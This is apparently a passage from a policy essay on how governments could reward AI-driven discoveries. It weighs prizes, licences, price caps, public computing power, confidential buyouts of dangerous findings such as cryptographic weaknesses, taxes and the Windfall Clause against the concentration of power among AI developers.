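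The score for AI models comes from OpenRouter, which lets customers switch easily between models. Its users are probably more willing than most to shop around, and Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about 66% of its activity in July 2026. The score also measures how much people use each model, which is weak evidence of which models can make important discoveries. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds even lower concentration, equivalent to about 28 AI model companies of equal size, but it counts business relationships instead of revenue. It also finds that concentration has been rising since late 2022.

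Competition seems to be holding prices down. *AI交易裂缝扩大* (2026), an October report from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the average price customers paid for Anthropic's models roughly halved in about a month. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

A four-month delay hardly matters to a chemist who wants a useful research tool, but it could decide who wins a prize for being first. Perhaps half a dozen developers have the strongest models and the computing power to run them at scale, so the industry is more concentrated for discoveries than Akimitsu's index suggests. But no single developer dominates. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks, used about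 0.6 million.

### Conditions a funder could attach

An open licence condition widens access the most, but a developer will accept it only if the reward is worth more than the patent it gives up. AI can reduce the reward the public has to pay, because doubts about who conceived a drug can lower the value of its patent. If those doubts halve the patent's value to $0.8 billion, a prize slightly above that would be enough.

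A funder could instead let the developer keep the patent but cap the price. At $31, 69 million people would buy the drug, up from 40 million at $60. The company would earn $759 million, which covers the $720 million. But if developing the drug required $1.33 billion, the figure based on Mulcahy and colleagues' average cost, no company would develop it under that cap.

A compulsory licence with a fee of $11 per user would lead to the same $31 price if competing manufacturers could make the drug for $20. The licence would also let them improve the drug. In *Overcoming Non-Cooperation*, Leaderman proposes building the whole patent system around licences that anyone can take, so that owners would be paid but could not get a court to stop others from using their inventions. The government should announce the fee in advance, because a surprise order would make companies wary of the next project.

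Forcing Bell to license its patents helped small companies build on them, and a similar order might do the same if one AI developer owned thousands of patents. It would work better for drugs than for algorithms, because a developer that expected such an order could keep an algorithm secret instead of patenting it.

Funders could also require winners to publish their methods. Winners can easily explain how to make a material or run an algorithm, and others need that information to use the discovery. They would be more reluctant to explain how the AI system found it, since this could help rivals make the next discovery. No developer would give away a $10 billion system to win a $20 million prize, but some might agree to publish a list of failed approaches, which would save other researchers from repeating them.

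Capping how much one developer can win would slow concentration, but it could leave problems unsolved. Suppose a sponsor offers 50 prizes of $20 million each for software methods and lets no one collect more than $300 million. A developer that could solve 40 of the problems would stop after 15. If nobody else could solve the other 25, society would go without those methods.

Paying less for later wins would be better. Once the AI system exists, each extra success costs the developer about $10 million in running costs, so it would keep going for slightly more than that. It would then receive about $550 million for all 40 methods instead of $800 million. But after running costs, this would leave $150 million to help pay for the system, down from $400 million, which weakens the incentive to build another one. The sponsor would also need to stop developers from entering under several names.

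Reserving some prizes for small teams would bring in more competitors but would barely reduce what large developers can win. Small teams will also probably rent their AI from large developers. If a team wins $1 million after spending $300,000 on access to a model, the developer has received the equivalent of almost a third of the prize. Reserved prizes may do more good for problems that depend on laboratory skill or local knowledge, where small teams can offer something that computing power can't.

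Publicly owned computing power addresses the source of the imbalance more directly. Tomašev and colleagues propose public reserves of it for basic research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. A public system a tenth as large would cost about $5 billion a year at the same prices, or roughly 3% of what the US government spends on research and development. Researchers could run downloadable models on it, but they would still lack access to the best closed models.

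For now, public laboratories are getting access to those models from the developers. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) promises $4 million of access to its coding tool for about 2,000 researchers in the US government's Genesis Mission. It also offers up to $10 million of model use for $2.5 million. This is a good deal for the researchers, but it makes public science depend on a company that can change its prices or withdraw a model.

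Public computing power wouldn't make any prize smaller, but developers would face more competition to win one. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the public will see little return if this computing power only subsidises private research. They suggest returning part of the royalties to the public system and requiring affordable prices for important technologies. They also propose vouchers for priority access to the system as a reward for treating neglected diseases. But if the largest developers won most of the vouchers, they would add public computing power to their own.

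### When the funder has too much power

Officials can misuse their control over rewards by overpaying friends or refusing to pay people who have earned the money. Hylton calls the first abuse looting and the second confiscation. Daguerre's pension looks a little like looting, and South Carolina's treatment of Eli Whitney was close to confiscation.

Even the fear of confiscation raises the amount a government must promise. If a company thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the government will refuse to pay, it needs a promise of $960 million before it will develop the drug that costs $720 million. A government that intends to pay still has to offer the extra $240 million, unless it can convince the company that it will pay.

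A government that is the only buyer of discoveries can decide which research happens. It could ignore diseases that affect unpopular groups or punish a developer for its politics. A developer with a patent can instead sell to private customers or in other countries.

This is the best argument for Hylton's combination of a patent and a prize, since the developer keeps the patent even if the government never pays. Hylton also expects the scheme to eliminate looting. That seems too optimistic, because somebody has to estimate what consumers gain. If officials overestimated the drug's $0.8 billion consumer gain by half, they would overpay the company by $400 million.

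Rulers long granted patents as a form of patronage, and Morriss and a co-author examine why governments later chose to limit their own discretion through law. Even with those limits, special interests have heavily influenced US patent and copyright law, according to a summary from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets.

Legal limits could restrain prize officials too. A funder could publish its criteria before the contest, put the money in a trust and give entrants a right of appeal. Having several independent funders would be safer still, since a developer treated badly by one could turn to another. The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines had some of these protections, including the World Bank's guarantee and an independent committee to judge the vaccines.

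AI developers could also gain influence over the funder. As part of the Genesis Mission, OpenAI plans to help map which scientific problems AI can already advance. The map would be useful to governments, but if an agency used it to choose prize targets, OpenAI, a likely winner, would have helped to choose them. Other developers and independent scientists should therefore have a say in the targets.

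### Discoveries too dangerous to release

Open access is the wrong goal for some discoveries. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

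*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies had given the first public warning three days earlier. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The weaknesses don't affect the main US standards for that encryption.

Anthropic did not automatically keep its results secret. It had recently published a different one, a theoretical attack, requiring a quantum computer, on two of the newer standards. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the attack only slightly weakened the mathematics behind those standards and posed no practical risk.

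None of the four mechanisms in its usual form suits the withheld discoveries. A patent normally requires publication, and an open licence condition would pay a developer to spread an attack. An AMC depends on buyers, and the most eager buyers of a way to break encryption might be criminals. A government could instead buy the discovery confidentially, as in a patent buyout but without releasing it.

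The buyer could pay a fixed fee for each weakness, half when the developer reports it and half once most users have a fix. It shouldn't base the price on how much damage the attack could do, because that would encourage developers to look for the worst attacks. If independent experts decided the details should never come out, the developer would still get the full amount, so it would have no financial reason to argue for or against publication. The developer should also have to give up any private use of the discovery, or it might exaggerate the danger to keep something valuable to itself.

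Secrecy also concentrates power. Two companies and one government now know about weaknesses in systems that people worldwide rely on. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the argument that restricting access concentrates power and that wider access may help people find countermeasures. They think openness may still be too risky in some fields, such as biology, and suggest letting vetted researchers work with dangerous knowledge under close monitoring.

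For encryption, secrecy can be temporary because a replacement already exists. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to it by mid-2027. Moving slowly is risky. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) describes an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting data they hope to unlock later. But there might be no such fix for a dangerous virus, and experts might have to keep its recipe secret indefinitely.

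### Should taxes share the gains instead?

A government could keep patents as they are and tax the profits. The tax would also cover money from trade secrets and ordinary AI services, which prizes and buyouts don't affect. This approach would keep the advantages that patents have when officials can't predict discoveries or judge their value.

But a tax doesn't lower the price of a patented product. In the drug example, a 50% tax on the company's $880 million profit would raise $440 million, but 40 million people would still go without the drug. Society's net gain would be about $1.81 billion, including the benefit of cutting other taxes. A $720 million prize with an open licence would yield $2.26 billion after its tax costs.

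Society as a whole would do better with the prize than with the patent and the tax unless the sponsor paid more than about $2.2 billion for the same drug. But at that price, the developer would keep a profit of about $1.5 billion instead of $440 million. The tax is therefore better at limiting the developer's wealth if officials are likely to overpay. It is also better if they would set the prize too low or never offer one, because then there would be no drug.

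A tax on large profits should let companies deduct the cost of failed drug candidates, or it would discourage further attempts. Taxes also mainly benefit the country that collects them. One danger of concentrated profits, according to *Democratising AI* (2023), is a wider gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag behind. The paper also notes concerns that taxes may be too small if a few developers earn enormous sums.

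A public wealth fund could own shares in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens, much as Alaska pays residents a dividend from its oil fund. Anthropic went public at a value of $1.5 trillion, so a 10% stake would have been worth $150 billion, or roughly $440 for each American. If the fund bought the stake at that price, the public would receive only the gains made after the purchase. The government would also profit when the company faced less competition, which would conflict with its job of enforcing competition law. Shares without voting rights would limit the government's influence over the company but would not remove that conflict.

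*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes a voluntary alternative. AI companies would promise in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative AI breakthrough could produce them. The money would benefit people everywhere, so it could reach countries that receive no tax from AI developers.

A promise to share windfall profits is cheap while such profits seem unlikely. If a company sees a 1% chance of a $1 trillion windfall and pledges 10% of it, the expected cost is $1 billion. If the chance rises to 20%, the same pledge costs $20 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI are growing extremely fast, so the easiest time to get their agreement may have passed.

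The clause might also make a race between developers safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race whose winner has to donate part of the prize, so companies compete for less. The less they mind giving the money away, the smaller the effect. Suppose a company pledges half of its windfall but minds donating a dollar only 40% as much as losing one. The pledge then makes winning worth 20% less to it. A company that didn't mind donating at all would race as hard as it would without the pledge.

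Companies might not keep the promise, and shareholders would have a strong reason to argue that profits were too small to trigger it. Donations alone would also leave patented products expensive. A company that had already recovered its costs could instead keep its promise by releasing patents. In the drug example, it would give up $1.6 billion, but users would gain $2.4 billion.
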